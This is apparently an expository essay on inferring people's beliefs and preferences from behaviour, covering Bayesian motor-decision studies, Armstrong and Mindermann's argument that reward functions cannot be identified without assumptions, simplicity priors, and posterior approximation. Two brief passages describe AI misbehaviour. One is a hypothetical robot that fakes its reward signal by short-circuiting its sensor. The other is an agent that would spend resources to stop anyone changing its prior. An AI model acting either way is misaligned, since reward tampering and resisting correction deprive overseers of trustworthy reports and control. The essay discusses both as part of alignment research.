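Someone who keeps throwing a ball short of its target may expect targets to be nearer than they are, or may think it worse to throw too far, perhaps because there is a window behind the target. In *Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors*, Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024) studied how far data can separate these explanations. They trained a neural network to find the best action for a wide range of beliefs, preferences and noise levels. The network replaced slow calculations, so they could compute a posterior over a person's beliefs and preferences in seconds.

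They simulated a person who throws short because she minds overshooting more than undershooting, then tried to recover the average distance she expected and how much more she minded overshooting. The posterior contained the true values, but the two quantities were strongly correlated. A nearer expected distance with a slightly stronger dislike of overshooting explained the throws about as well as a farther one with a much stronger dislike. Across 100 simulated datasets, giving the program the true value of one quantity made its estimate of the other more accurate.

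Straub and colleagues also simulated a remedy, making the target harder to see on some trials. People rely more on their expectations when they see poorly. In the model, the prior's weight in a person's estimate (on a logarithmic scale) is σ²/(σ² + σ₀²), where σ is the noise in what she sees and σ₀ is the spread of her prior. With the simulated value σ₀ = 0.2, the weight is 0.2 when σ = 0.1 and 0.5 when σ = 0.2. Blurring the target therefore gives the prior much more weight without changing the cost of effort. With 45 trials at each of the two noise levels, the program estimated both the prior and the cost of effort precisely. With 90 trials at a single level, the estimates were less certain and more strongly correlated.

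This remedy works because, in these models, costs depend on the size of the miss and the effort, but not separately on where the target is. If costs could vary freely with the target's position, blurring would achieve nothing. We could multiply the prior by any positive φ(s), divide the loss by φ(s) and leave the likelihood alone, and the new model would predict the same behaviour as the old one at every level of blur. The restriction has the same role as state-independent utility in Savage's theorem. It is easier to defend in the laboratory, because a missed target at two metres probably matters about as much as one at three, but we can't confirm it from the throws.

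The choice of cost function can matter in data from real people. Straub and colleagues fitted seven cost functions to data from throwing bean bags, sliding a simulated puck and producing a force of a given strength. They present one participant from each task in detail. The bean-bag thrower threw too far at near targets and too short at far ones. In the fitted model, this happened because the thrower expected a distance close to the true average. For the puck, the estimates of the prior were very uncertain, and the data were not enough to choose between the cost functions. For the force task, different cost functions led to widely different conclusions about what the participant had expected.

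In *People's cost functions in sensorimotor decision-making reveal complex effort costs*, Niehues, Straub and Rothkopf (May 2026) examined a wider range of published experiments. Researchers usually assume quadratic costs, which grow with the square of the error and are the same in both directions, but an asymmetric cost function always described people's behaviour better. Most of the best-fitting functions also included a cost of effort. In most tasks, the estimated priors matched the true distribution of targets well, which lends some support to the common assumption that people's beliefs are accurate. But the researchers estimated priors and costs together, so both estimates depend on which cost functions they compared.

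### Swapping one equivalent pair for another

All of these methods assume that people have a prior and a cost function. People might instead learn what to do by trial and error, without representing either. After enough practice, they would behave the same way as people who do represent them, so settled behaviour cannot show which kind of learner someone is.

Sohn and Jazayeri (2021), in *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*, turned the degeneracy into a test. In colour vision, metamers are lights of different composition that look the same. Prior–cost metamers are different pairs of a prior and a cost function that have the same optimal policy. Sohn and Jazayeri had people perform a task under one pair, then switched to its metamer and tested whether people were sensitive to the change.

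The umbrella case shows why behaviour during a change can provide information that settled behaviour does not. Suppose Ines's surroundings change until Omar's numbers are the correct ones. It now rains on half of all days, getting wet is less unpleasant and umbrellas are heavier. Taking the umbrella is still the best policy, so if Ines has simply learned to take it, she has no reason to stop. But if she keeps track of the weather separately from how unpleasant it is to get wet or carry an umbrella, she has to learn about both changes and may learn about one sooner. If she notices at once that getting wet is less unpleasant and umbrellas are heavier, but still expects rain on 20% of days, the umbrella is worth −0.48 to her and she leaves it at home. She starts carrying it again only when she has noticed how often it now rains.

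Sohn and Jazayeri used two tasks that Bayesian theory had long seemed to explain. In interval timing, people judge durations. In visuomotor rotation, people reach for a target while the display rotates their visible movement, so they have to aim to one side. The experiments supported the Bayesian account only for interval timing, where people do seem to learn separate models of which durations to expect and the penalties for errors. A Bayesian model may still predict how people aim once they have adapted to the rotation, but its prior and cost function may not correspond to anything they have learned.

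## Unknown rationality, and why preferring simple explanations does not help

Ines and Omar differed in what they believed and what they wanted, but both chose whatever they expected to be best. Real people also forget things, give in to temptation and misjudge prices, so an observer of real behaviour has to infer both the planner and the reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the observer then can't learn anything about the reward function from behaviour without assuming something about the planner. They also argued that a general preference for simple explanations is not enough.

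In the paper's setup, the observer knows how the environment works and knows the person's complete policy, which is deterministic, so she would learn nothing more by watching for longer.

### Any reward fits any policy

According to their first theorem, for every policy π and every reward function R there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it is given. The second half of the theorem is that any planner that can produce π does so for some reward function. So the observed policy rules out no reward functions, and it rules out only the planners that could never have produced it.

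Counting the possible planners in a small example shows what this means for a Bayesian. Suppose Maya divides her time between the flat and the cabin as before, but without any randomness. She has two options in each of two places, which makes four possible policies: always choose the cabin, always choose the flat, always stay put, and always switch. Let R be a reward of 1 whenever she chooses the cabin and −1 whenever she chooses the flat. The only candidate rewards are R, −R, and a reward of 0 for everything. A planner assigns one of the four policies to each of the three rewards, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 planners.

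Maya always chooses the cabin. A planner that turns R into this behaviour can turn each of the other two rewards into any of the four possible behaviours, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 such planners. Likewise, 16 planners turn the zero reward into this behaviour, and 16 turn −R into it. An observer who started with all 192 combinations of planner and reward equally probable now has 48 left, 16 for each reward. The observer therefore still gives each reward a probability of one third, the same as before observing Maya.

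What she lacks is a probability for each planner, P(p). The likelihood of a reward is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p),

where the sum runs over all planners, and it has no value until somebody supplies P(p). Suppose the observer thinks there is a 50% chance that Maya plans perfectly, choosing at random when everything is worth the same, and spreads the other 50% evenly over the 64 planners. Then the probability that Maya likes the cabin rises to 62.5%, while indifference gets 25% and dislike 12.5%. The whole change comes from the assumption about her planning. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, likewise obtain guarantees for inferring someone's reward only after restricting how that person learns to decide.

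Observing Maya in new environments does not help here, although it can remove the experimental ambiguity that Amin and Singh described. The negated account of her café visits predicts the same behaviour as the original account in every environment we could put her in, and a similar negated account exists for any person.

### The cost of acting on the wrong reward

Suppose a driver takes over Maya's travel for ten days and decides where she spends each day. Ten days at the cabin are worth 10 to her under R and −10 under −R. If the driver chooses the cabin for all ten days and −R is true, she gets −10 when she could have had 10 by staying in town. This shortfall of 20 is called regret, and it is the largest possible in this example. A cautious driver might divide the days equally between the cabin and town. Maya then gets 0 under either reward, so the regret is 10 either way. No plan has a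 lower worst-case regret.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved the general version. Write Reg(π, R) for the regret of following policy π when the true reward is R. Then for every policy π,

max Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ max Reg(π′, R),

where the left side takes the worst reward for π, and the right side takes the worst combination of any policy and any reward. However carefully we choose a policy, its worst case is at least half as bad as the worst case there is.

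The proof concerns a machine whose reward sensor may be faulty. One example is a household robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits the sensor and produces the highest possible reading. The robot can't be sure that this reading is false, because if any fault is possible, the false reading could instead be the one it gets for baking cakes. The proof pairs each possible world with another in which the true reward is reversed and the fault differs in just the way needed to produce the same readings. The robot can't tell which of the two worlds it is in, and the more true reward its behaviour gets in one, the less it would get in the other.

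Armstrong and Mindermann apply the bound to people by treating a person's behaviour as a corrupted version of the behaviour that would be best for her, with the planner as the source of the corruption. A reviewer of an earlier draft, whose comments were published by the machine learning conference NeurIPS (2018), objected that this part was hardly new, since the planner just replaces the faulty sensor. The reviewer advised them to emphasise their claim about simplicity instead. That claim is more interesting because results like these usually disappear when simple hypotheses get a higher prior.

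### Simplicity measured in bits

Results of this kind are called no-free-lunch theorems. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) states that no single algorithm can solve all problems well "without making strong assumptions". The usual response is to assume that the world is fairly simple. The standard measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity. For a fixed programming language L, the complexity K(x) of an object x is the length, in bits, of the shortest program in L that outputs x. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity because a short loop prints them. Most strings of that length cannot be printed by a program much shorter than the string itself.

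A simplicity prior gives x a weight of about 2^(−K(x)), so each additional bit halves the weight. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves that a prior of this kind does provide a free lunch, though possibly a small one. Nobody can compute K in general, so real systems can only approximate it. If learning with the exact prior failed to reveal what people want, there would be little reason to expect an approximation to do better.

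### Four unwelcome explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann begin with three degenerate decompositions, each of which we can build directly from the policy π.

The first pair combines a reward of zero with the "indifferent" planner, which returns π for every reward. The second combines a "greedy" planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with R_π, the trivial reward that Cao and colleagues mention, which gives 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else. The third reverses the second. Its planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and its reward function, −R_π, gives −1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else. All three pairs return exactly π.

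To these they add the negated version of whatever decomposition we would consider reasonable.

Suppose that on rainy Fridays Maya drives to the cabin and leaves the keys at home. Most of us would say she forgot them. The table shows how the other accounts explain her leaving them.

| Account | Reward function | Planner | The forgotten keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | Likes being in the cabin | Mostly competent, forgetful in the rain | A mistake |
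| Indifferent | Zero everywhere | Follows π regardless | Neither good nor bad for her |
| Greedy | 1 for whatever she does | Takes the best immediate action | Exactly what she wanted |
| Anti-greedy | −1 for whatever she does | Takes the worst immediate action | As bad as everything else she does |
| Negated | Dislikes being in the cabin | Mostly self-defeating | A rare success |

Every action she takes is correct under the indifferent and greedy accounts and a mistake under the anti-greedy one, so none of the three can be used to tell which of her actions are mistakes.

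### Why the degenerate accounts are short

To compare the lengths of two accounts, we need to know how many bits it takes to turn one into the other. Armstrong and Mindermann consider four conversions that can be applied to any pair (p, R). The first three produce the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy accounts of the same behaviour, and the fourth produces the negated pair (−p, −R). They call a language c-reasonable if none of these conversions ever adds more than c bits to the shortest description of a pair. The conversions are easy to write in ordinary programming languages. The greedy planner, for example, only needs a loop that finds the available action with the highest reward.

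Their Proposition 7 then follows quickly. Take the simplest pair that fits the policy, whatever it may be, and call it (p*, R*). Run its program and apply p* to R*, which yields π. Now add the instruction "return π whatever the reward" and a reward of zero. The result is a program for the indifferent account, so

K(indifferent planner, 0) ≤ K(p*, R*) + c.

The same reasoning applies to the greedy and anti-greedy accounts, so all three are within c bits of the simplest explanation of the policy.

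Proposition 8 concerns the negated pair. Negating a pair adds at most c bits to its length. Negating it again restores the original, so the original is at most c bits longer than its negation. The two lengths therefore differ by at most c bits.

Neither proposition depends on any fact about human beings. They hold equally for a thermostat or a chess program, provided the language is c-reasonable.

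### How small is a small difference?

The argument now depends on the size of c. Under a simplicity prior, a difference of 10 bits means odds of 2^10, or about 1,000 to 1, even though a programmer would call it negligible. A twenty-character line of code, at eight bits per character, takes up 160 bits, which corresponds to odds of about 10^48 to 1.

So an account can be within c bits of the simplest one and still be very improbable. Suppose the reasonable account of Maya were the simplest, and the four accounts above were each 10 bits longer. Among these five, the reasonable one would have a probability of 1024/1028, or 99.6%. Propositions 7 and 8 do not exclude this. The NeurIPS reviewer who found the regret bound unoriginal also complained that the draft put no upper limit on its constant, and that the number of pairs counted as "simplest" grew exponentially with it. The published paper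 replaced that constant with a c-reasonable language, but it still leaves the reader to judge whether c is "intuitively low enough".

The number of rival accounts matters as well as their length. If 500 unreasonable accounts were each 10 bits longer than the reasonable one, together they would have about half its weight, and its probability would drop to 67%.

The length of an account also depends on the language it is written in. For any two languages, the complexity of every object differs by at most a fixed constant, the length of a translator from one to the other, but this constant can be as large as we like. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that one could design a language in which the symbol "0" stands for the reasonable account of a person and everything else takes a very long program. In ordinary prediction, the choice of language matters less over time, because a hypothesis that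 happens to be short in a strange language will eventually make a false prediction. Here the choice continues to matter, because all these accounts predict the same behaviour and no observation can change the odds between them.

People may find the reasonable account simple because their own "language" has a lot of knowledge about other humans built in. "She forgot the keys" seems a short explanation to us, but defining forgetting for a machine with no knowledge of people would take a long program. We could make reasonable accounts short by adding such concepts to the programming language, but the language would then contain the assumptions about human planning that simplicity was supposed to make unnecessary.

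Negation is easier to judge. Instructions to pick the largest number and to pick the smallest are about equally long in most languages, as are 3 and −3 if every number carries a sign. There seems to be no general reason why liking the cabin should be simpler than disliking it, so we probably reject the negated account for some reason other than its length.

### Are reasonable accounts longer?

A preference for simple explanations favours the degenerate accounts only if the reasonable account is more than trivially longer than they are. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is (Conjecture 9), but don't claim to prove it. A proof would need an exact definition of "reasonable", which they say would probably already solve the whole problem. They offer three kinds of support for the conjecture.

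The first argument is that human irrationality is itself complicated. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods. This is an example of anchoring, the tendency to let an irrelevant number influence a judgement. A decomposition has to specify exactly how strong the effect is, why it appears to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how it differs between individuals. The second argument is that people disagree about what is rational. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Subjects in an experiment by Slovic and Tversky disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Choosing one decomposition therefore means making many choices that the policy doesn't determine. The third argument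 is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour and have not found one.

The strength of the anchoring effect, though, is part of the policy. If seeing a high number makes someone pay more for chocolate, any complete description of her behaviour already includes how much more, so the degenerate accounts need those bits too. The reasonable account adds the judgement that paying more because of the number is an error, while paying more for better chocolate is not. Specifying this judgement may take many bits or only a few, depending on whether a short rule distinguishes the errors from the rest of her behaviour.

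Disagreement between judges doesn't clearly make reasonable accounts improbable as a group either. Suppose the judges disagree on 100 independent yes-or-no questions about what counts as a mistake. Specifying one judge's answers takes 100 bits, so each account's weight falls by a factor of 2^100. But there are 2^100 such accounts, so their combined weight is what a single account would have had without the questions. The penalty therefore matters to an observer who wants a particular set of answers, but not to one who would accept any of them.

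People have long failed to find a simple route, but nobody has found the shortest program for a human policy either. We are comparing two unknown lengths, so the failure to find a short description is weaker evidence than it would be if we knew one of them.

Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, put the point in terms of entropy, which measures how uncertain we are about something, in bits. They write

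H(R, p) > H(π),

meaning that there is more to learn about the reward and planner together than about the policy. In the counting example, the 192 combinations of planner and reward make 7.6 bits, and the four policies make 2. Learning Maya's policy therefore leaves 5.6 bits unknown, which extra assumptions would have to provide. This is a good description of the ambiguity, but it doesn't establish Conjecture 9. The inequality compares how many possibilities there are, whereas the conjecture compares the length of one reasonable account with the lengths of its degenerate rivals.

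The reasonable account could be very long and still be the simplest. Suppose the shortest program for Maya's behaviour works by simulating her wants and her fallible planning. We would have to add a few instructions to this program to produce the indifferent account, so the indifferent account would be slightly longer than the reasonable one. In that case, a simplicity prior would give the right answer even if human bias is very complex.

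*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) raises a different challenge by denying that human values are irreducibly complex. People want many things as a means to other things, so an observer who knows some of a person's values can infer others. For example, someone who wants to keep her job probably also wants to arrive on time. This may well be right about values, but it doesn't settle which account of her behaviour has the shortest description. If a person's reward function has a short description, then so does her behaviour, and the degenerate accounts become shorter along with the reasonable one. The inference from ends to means also assumes that people are reasonably good at choosing means, which is an assumption about the planner.

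Even if the shortest program for Maya's behaviour does simulate her mind, it may contain habits, cravings, moods and plans without separating them into a planner and a reward function. Somebody would then have to decide whether a craving is something she wants or something that gets in the way of what she wants, and they couldn't tell from the program's length.

The conjecture remains plausible for a language with no built-in knowledge of people, but the case for it is much weaker than the proofs of Propositions 7 and 8.

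### Counting computing time

Slowness might be a reason to exclude the degenerate accounts. To find the best action under R_π, the greedy planner has to check the reward of every available action, running the policy again each time. With a thousand actions, it runs the policy a thousand times when once would be enough.

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures of complexity that include running time. Both add the lengths of the planner and reward programs. One then adds the logarithm of the running time, and the other adds the running time itself. Under the first measure, the greedy account's complexity rises rather little, since a thousandfold increase in running time adds only about 10 bits. Under the second, it could rise a lot.

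Neither measure affects the indifferent account, which runs the policy once and never uses the reward. The greedy account can also be made fast if the planner may read the reward's program instead of only querying it for values. The planner checks whether the program has the form "1 if this is what π does, otherwise 0". If it does, the planner runs π once and takes that action. Otherwise, it compares the actions as usual. It is still the greedy planner, because it chooses the same action as before whatever the reward.

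Other proposals also fail. Limiting only the reward's complexity still allows the indifferent account, whose reward is zero, and limiting only the planner's complexity still allows the greedy one. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three accounts, but not a mixture in which Maya is indifferent when she is at the flat and greedy when she is at the cabin.

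These arguments show that degenerate accounts are close in complexity to the policy itself. They don't show that the reasonable account is more complex than the degenerate ones, so counting computing time leaves Conjecture 9 just as uncertain.

A more ambitious idea is to measure how much a goal explains. "It wants to win at chess" is a short description, but any program that plays as well as a strong player is either long or slow, so the goal explains behaviour that is hard to produce. R_π explains nothing in this sense, because it contains the whole policy and takes as long to describe. A measure based on this difference would reject contrived goals and keep informative ones, but it still wouldn't give us a unique goal. The discussion of *the learning theoretic agenda status 2023*, an overview of a research programme in AI alignment, includes a counterexample to a conjecture about a measure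 of this type. If the agent never takes some action, we can set the utility of everything that follows that action to zero, and the agent's policy remains optimal. The approach also considers only goals that the agent achieves well, so it rules out the negated account by assumption.

### One planner for many people

If Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is sound, a similar argument should apply to physics, though few physicists worry about it. We could describe the history of the universe by an empty starting condition and a law that lists everything that happens, or by a starting condition that contains the whole history and a law that does nothing. Both descriptions are only slightly longer than the shortest description of that history.

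The choice between theories that make the same predictions rarely matters when they are used only for prediction. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper, imagines a theory in which invisible angels push all particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. Anyone using the angel theory would make the same predictions as someone using general relativity. Two accounts of a person can also agree on everything she does, but a machine that tried to give her what she wants would act very differently under each. A comment on the same page gives the example of heroin. Most people don't take it, but someone who tried it might well want more. An observer could conclude that people don't want heroin, or that they want it and are making a mistake by not trying it.

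Physicists also know many of the inputs. They can set up a starting condition, observe the result, and then try a different one. Nobody can install a reward function in a person to see what behaviour her planner produces from it. The closest substitute is a large number of people who presumably want different things but decide in similar ways. Could we identify the planner by requiring it to be the same for all of them?

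Assuming a shared planner helps a little in the counting example. Suppose Maya's brother Leo always chooses the flat. If the two share a planner, they can't have the same reward, because the planner would then make them behave the same way. That leaves 3 × 2 = 6 ways to assign rewards to them, with 4 planners for each, or 24 combinations. Maya likes the cabin in 8 of these, is indifferent in 8 and dislikes it in 8. The observer has learned that the two want different things, but still doesn't know what either of them wants.

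Requiring everyone to share one planner rules out the indifferent account as soon as two people behave differently. It does not rule out the greedy account, because one greedy planner can serve everybody if each person has her own reward, R_π. The greedy account also stays short. A program can produce it by running the simplest shared account of fifty people to get their fifty policies, then converting each policy into a reward for following it. The conversion is a single loop whose code is the same length for fifty people as for two, so the argument behind Proposition 7 still works.

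It works because the program for the fifty contrived rewards can contain the shared planner once and use it fifty times. We can prevent this by choosing a prior that treats people's rewards as independent, so that each needs a complete description. Suppose the planner takes 1,000 bits to describe and each person's reward takes 100. The reasonable account then takes 1,000 + 50 × 100 = 6,000 bits. If the shortest description of a person's behaviour consists of the planner and her reward, each contrived reward takes 1,100 bits, and all fifty take 55,000. The greedy account is then 49,000 bits longer, and no plausible choice of language would make up the difference.

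Assuming a shared planner and independent rewards therefore avoids the greedy account, but behaviour alone can't confirm either assumption. It doesn't avoid the negated account, because one reversed planner and fifty reversed rewards still take about 6,000 bits to describe if the language treats plus and minus alike.

Preferring simple explanations also tends to draw the line between planner and reward in the wrong place. Nearly everyone dislikes pain, and writing "avoid pain, whatever the reward" into the planner once is shorter than listing pain in fifty people's rewards. The simplest explanation therefore treats this shared desire as part of how people decide. If only one person has an irrational fear, it is shorter to include it in her reward, which treats the fear as part of what she wants. The method separates what people share from what is particular to each person, but people share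 some errors and differ in some desires.

### Confidence in the wrong account

If Conjecture 9 is true and the reasonable account of Maya is 50 bits longer than the indifferent one, a simplicity prior favours the indifferent account by about 10^15 to 1. An observer with this prior would be almost certain that Maya doesn't want anything. Watching her for a lifetime wouldn't change these odds, because both accounts fit everything she does.

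The observer who gave all 64 planners the same probability was in a better position. She learned nothing about Maya's reward, but she gave each of the three possible rewards a probability of one third, so she had a reason to hedge or ask that an observer who was certain would not have.

The simplicity prior doesn't even determine which degenerate account ranks first. All three are within c bits of the minimum, and their order depends on how the language expresses a loop, a minus sign or an unused input. If the indifferent account ranks first, nothing anyone does for Maya matters to her. If the greedy one does, reminding her to take her keys on a rainy Friday would frustrate her wishes. If the anti-greedy one does, a helpful friend should stop her from doing whatever she is about to do.

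## What a posterior looks like when the data cannot decide

When several accounts fit a person's behaviour equally well, Bayesian updating leaves their relative probabilities as they were in the prior. The posterior over those accounts is therefore as broad or as narrow as the prior. The observer who gave each of Maya's possible rewards a probability of one third and the observer who was almost certain that she wants nothing both updated correctly.

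### What the data determine, and the rest

To see why, divide the unknowns into two parts. Let φ be everything that affects the probability of the data D, and let ψ be whatever else we need to complete the account. Then p(D | φ, ψ) = p(D | φ), and Bayes' rule gives

p(φ, ψ | D) ∝ p(D | φ) × p(φ) × p(ψ | φ).

The first two factors, rescaled, are the posterior of φ. So

p(φ, ψ | D) = p(φ | D) × p(ψ | φ).

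As data accumulate, p(φ | D) narrows to the true value of φ. The other factor, p(ψ | φ), comes from the prior and does not depend on the data. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (Gustafson, 2020) calls this kind of division a "transparent parameterization", because it shows which part of a conclusion the data can affect.

For Maya's morning choice between the two cafés, φ is the number k(v_B − q v_A), which her choices determine, and ψ is the account that produces it. In this example, the four accounts have prior probabilities of 0.60 for H1 (she likes B better and knows that A is open), 0.20 for H2 (she loves A but thinks it is shut), 0.19 for H3 (she likes A nearly as much as B and chooses more consistently) and 0.01 for M (she wants the opposite of what she chooses). If she goes to B on 880 of the next 1,000 mornings, every account gives that exact sequence of choices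 a probability of about 4 × 10^−160. Bayes' rule multiplies all four priors by this same number, so after rescaling, the posterior probabilities equal the priors.

The odds among the four accounts would also stay the same if she went to B on only 500 of the mornings. All four would then fit badly, so the observer should look for accounts with a different φ.

A posterior like this is hard to summarise in one number. The average value of café A over the four accounts is 0.60 × 1 + 0.20 × 10 + 0.19 × 2 + 0.01 × (−1) = 2.97. Two thirds of that comes from H2, which has a probability of 20%. An observer who reported the average would suggest that A is worth about as much to Maya as B, although A's value is not between 2 and 10 under any of the four accounts.

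A second observer might start with 0.97 on H1 and 0.01 on each of the others. After the same thousand mornings she still has 0.97 on H1, and no one could tell from her posterior alone that she had been that confident from the start. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, points out that a proper prior, meaning one whose probabilities add up to one, always yields a posterior, but that for some quantities the posterior is identical to the prior.

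### Learning about ψ through the prior

Data can still change the probabilities of ψ indirectly if the prior links ψ to φ. Suppose an observer knows that k = 1 and v_B = 3, so that Maya's choices determine the product q × v_A = 1. The observer's prior treats all beliefs q between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and all values of v_A between 0 and 10 as equally likely. A belief below 0.1 is now impossible, because A would have to be worth more than 10. Among the remaining beliefs, the posterior density is proportional to 1/q, since a narrow range of products around 1 corresponds to a range of v_A that is 1/q times as wide. The probability that q is below one half rises from 50% to 70%, and the probability that A is worth more than 5 falls from 50% to 30%.

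That is real learning, but more mornings would only confirm that the product is 1. They would not change the 70% or the 30%. *Bayesian analysis in moment inequality models* proves a similar result for economic models in which the data narrow a quantity to a region. As data accumulate, the posterior vanishes exponentially fast outside the region but stays above some positive level inside it.

Frequentists, who don't use priors, report only the region, which here is every v_A from 1 to 10. A Bayesian also reports a distribution over it. The most probable values, which together hold 90% of her posterior probability, run from 1 to about 7.9. This range leaves out values that fit Maya's choices exactly as well. *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models* (Moon and Schorfheide, 2012) shows that in large samples, Bayesian sets of most probable values generally exclude part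 of the estimated region, while frequentist confidence sets extend slightly beyond it.

The value of the extra detail depends on the prior, and a prior can look neutral without being so. Another observer might spread her prior evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that v_A is as likely to lie between 0.1 and 1 as between 1 and 10. The probability that q is below one half is then 44% instead of 70%. When Zheng, D'Amour and Franks studied the effects of several medical or social treatments with hidden common causes, their results also depended heavily on the prior and on how they wrote the model down, "often in surprising ways". If the observer sets no upper limit on v_A, the density 1/q continues down to q = 0 and its integral is infinite, so she has no posterior. Poirier warns of this danger with improper priors.

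The prior can even make data appear to support an assumption that nobody can test. In Gustafson's example, a study tested blood samples from 787 people for HIV and recorded 699 negative results and 52 positive ones, with 36 results missing. If any share of the missing results could be positive, between 6.6% and 11.2% of the group were infected, and the posterior for that share is uniform whatever the data. If people with missing results were as likely to be infected as the others, the figure is about 6.9%. The recorded results cannot show whether that assumption is true, but when Gustafson gave it a prior probability of 50%, its posterior probability was 79%.

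The increase came from how few results were missing, not from who was infected. Gustafson's prior without the assumption was centred on about half the results being missing, whereas the prior with it made every missing share equally likely. The small share observed was therefore more probable under the second prior. If m is the missing share, even unlimited data would multiply the odds by only 1/(6m(1 − m)), or about 3.8 here.

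The same effect occurs with Maya. In one account, she knows that A is open, and v_A can be anywhere between 0 and 10. In the other, v_A has the same range, but q can also be anywhere between 0 and 1. Once her choices have fixed the product of q and v_A at 1, the odds shift towards the second account by a factor of 2.3. If the range for v_A ran to 100 instead, the factor would be 4.6, so changing an arbitrary upper limit would double the apparent evidence that she is unsure whether the café is open. This problem does not arise for H1, H2, H3 and M, but only because each specifies its numbers exactly, with the same φ.

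### Different mechanisms and different labels

Two hypotheses that fit the data equally well may describe two different people, or the same person in two ways. Bengio and colleagues give an example of two descriptions of the same thing in their account of the Scientist AI's world model. In one causal model, an object's mass in kilograms determines its mass in pounds, and in another the reverse holds. No data can distinguish the two. They also point out that differently written programs can implement the same causal model, so several of the world model's hypotheses can be true at once.

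We can rewrite H1 in this way by halving k and doubling every value, so that the closed café is worth 0, A is worth 2 and B is worth 6. This changes the unit of value but nothing about Maya. H1 and H2, however, can't both be true, because in one she knows that A is open and in the other she is nearly sure that it is shut.

Confusing the two cases distorts the posterior. If an observer lists H1 in ten units and H2 in one, and gives all eleven entries the same prior, H1 starts with 91% of the probability only because she listed it more often. Her posterior also looks broad, mostly because it spreads H1's probability over ten entries that differ only in their units. She can avoid this by grouping equivalent descriptions before she assigns probabilities, though recognising them can be difficult. Bengio and colleagues expect that their predictor will have to learn which programs are equivalent.

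M is harder to classify. It predicts the same behaviour as H1 in every environment. If "value" is only a number in a formula for choices, M is H1 with the signs reversed, and its 1% doesn't represent a separate possibility. If "value" means what Maya would enjoy or what would be good for her, M is a different claim about her, which is false if H1 is true.

Armstrong's *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares general relativity with the angel theory, which makes the same predictions. No observation will ever change the relative probability of the two theories, and the same is true of two sets of preferences that predict the same behaviour. In physics this is harmless in practice, but a machine that serves someone has to act on one set of preferences or the other. A comment on the page gives the example of a man who drinks coffee every day. He may like coffee, or he may wish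 he drank less but be unable to wake up without it. A helpful machine would bring him coffee in the first case and help him cut down in the second.

Another comment points out that even in physics the difference would matter to an agent that cared about angels. It could never learn whether they exist, so its prior would determine how it acts, and it would give up resources to stop anyone from changing that prior. A machine that cares what Maya values is in much the same position.

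### When the posterior is only approximate

Computing the exact posterior is practical for four accounts of Maya, but not for a world model with countless hypotheses about millions of people. Such a model has to approximate the posterior, and the approximation can remove accounts that neither the prior nor the data ruled out.

Variational inference approximates the posterior with the closest distribution from a family that is easy to compute with. The usual measure of closeness, the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises an approximation heavily for giving probability to hypotheses the posterior rules out, but only mildly for omitting hypotheses it supports. The common "mean-field" version also treats all the unknowns as independent.

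In Maya's example, H1 combines q = 1 with v_A = 1, and H2 combines q = 0.1 with v_A = 10. If the approximation treats q and v_A as independent and gives some probability to both accounts, it must also give some to q = 1 with v_A = 10. With those values, Maya would know her favourite café is open and would go to B less than once in a thousand mornings, which the data rule out. The best approximation therefore gives H2 no probability, although the exact posterior between H1 and H2 is 75% to 25%.

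Sheng, Wu and González-Sanz (2025), in *Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference*, proved in general that when a posterior has two components far enough apart along two coordinates, every optimal mean-field approximation puts nearly all its probability on one of them. If the components are completely separate and each has independent coordinates, the approximation keeps whichever has more than half the weight, so it switches to the other component when the first one's weight falls from 51% to 49%. In an experiment with two equal components, the initialisation determined which one the approximation kept. Sheng and colleagues recovered both components by rotating the coordinates, so that the approximation no longer had to treat the original ones as independent.

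Another remedy is annealing, which starts with a flattened version of the posterior and sharpens it gradually. *Annealing in variational inference mitigates mode collapse* (2026) found that this recovers all the components only if the starting temperature and the rate of cooling suit each other.

Markov chain Monte Carlo methods explore a posterior in small random steps. They don't force the unknowns to be independent, but they can get stuck. To move from H1 to M, a sampler has to change k from 1 to −1, passing through k = 0, where Maya chooses at random. That hypothesis is about 10^14 times less probable than either H1 or M after a hundred mornings, and about 10^141 times less after the thousand. Longer records don't change the exact odds between H1 and M, but they make the sampler ever less likely to move from one to the other.

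Bengio has also helped develop GFlowNets, neural networks that build an object step by step and learn to produce each object with a probability proportional to its score. If the objects are hypotheses and the score is prior times likelihood, a perfectly trained GFlowNet samples from the posterior. But training corrects only the paths the network tries. *Boosted GFlowNets* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which the network finds the hypotheses that are easy to reach, gathers most of its experience around them, and seldom gets a signal about the others, even though its training error can look settled.

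*Mixture of GFlowNets* (Younis, Viviano and colleagues, 2026) measured the losses on a plant-breeding-style design task in genomics with 1,024 best solutions. Each method used 64 networks and the same total number of trials. Networks that shared their updates found 20% of the solutions, and independent networks found 31%. A new method, which assigns each network its own region and passes on attempts that belong elsewhere, found 39%, so it still missed most of the solutions in that number of trials.

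*Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training* (2026) reports a related problem in language models trained this way: their variety drops sharply in the first few words, and answers that should differ begin almost identically. A world model that writes its hypotheses in sentences could therefore produce mostly explanations that begin with Maya liking B, and few that begin with her thinking A is shut, even if both are probable under the posterior.

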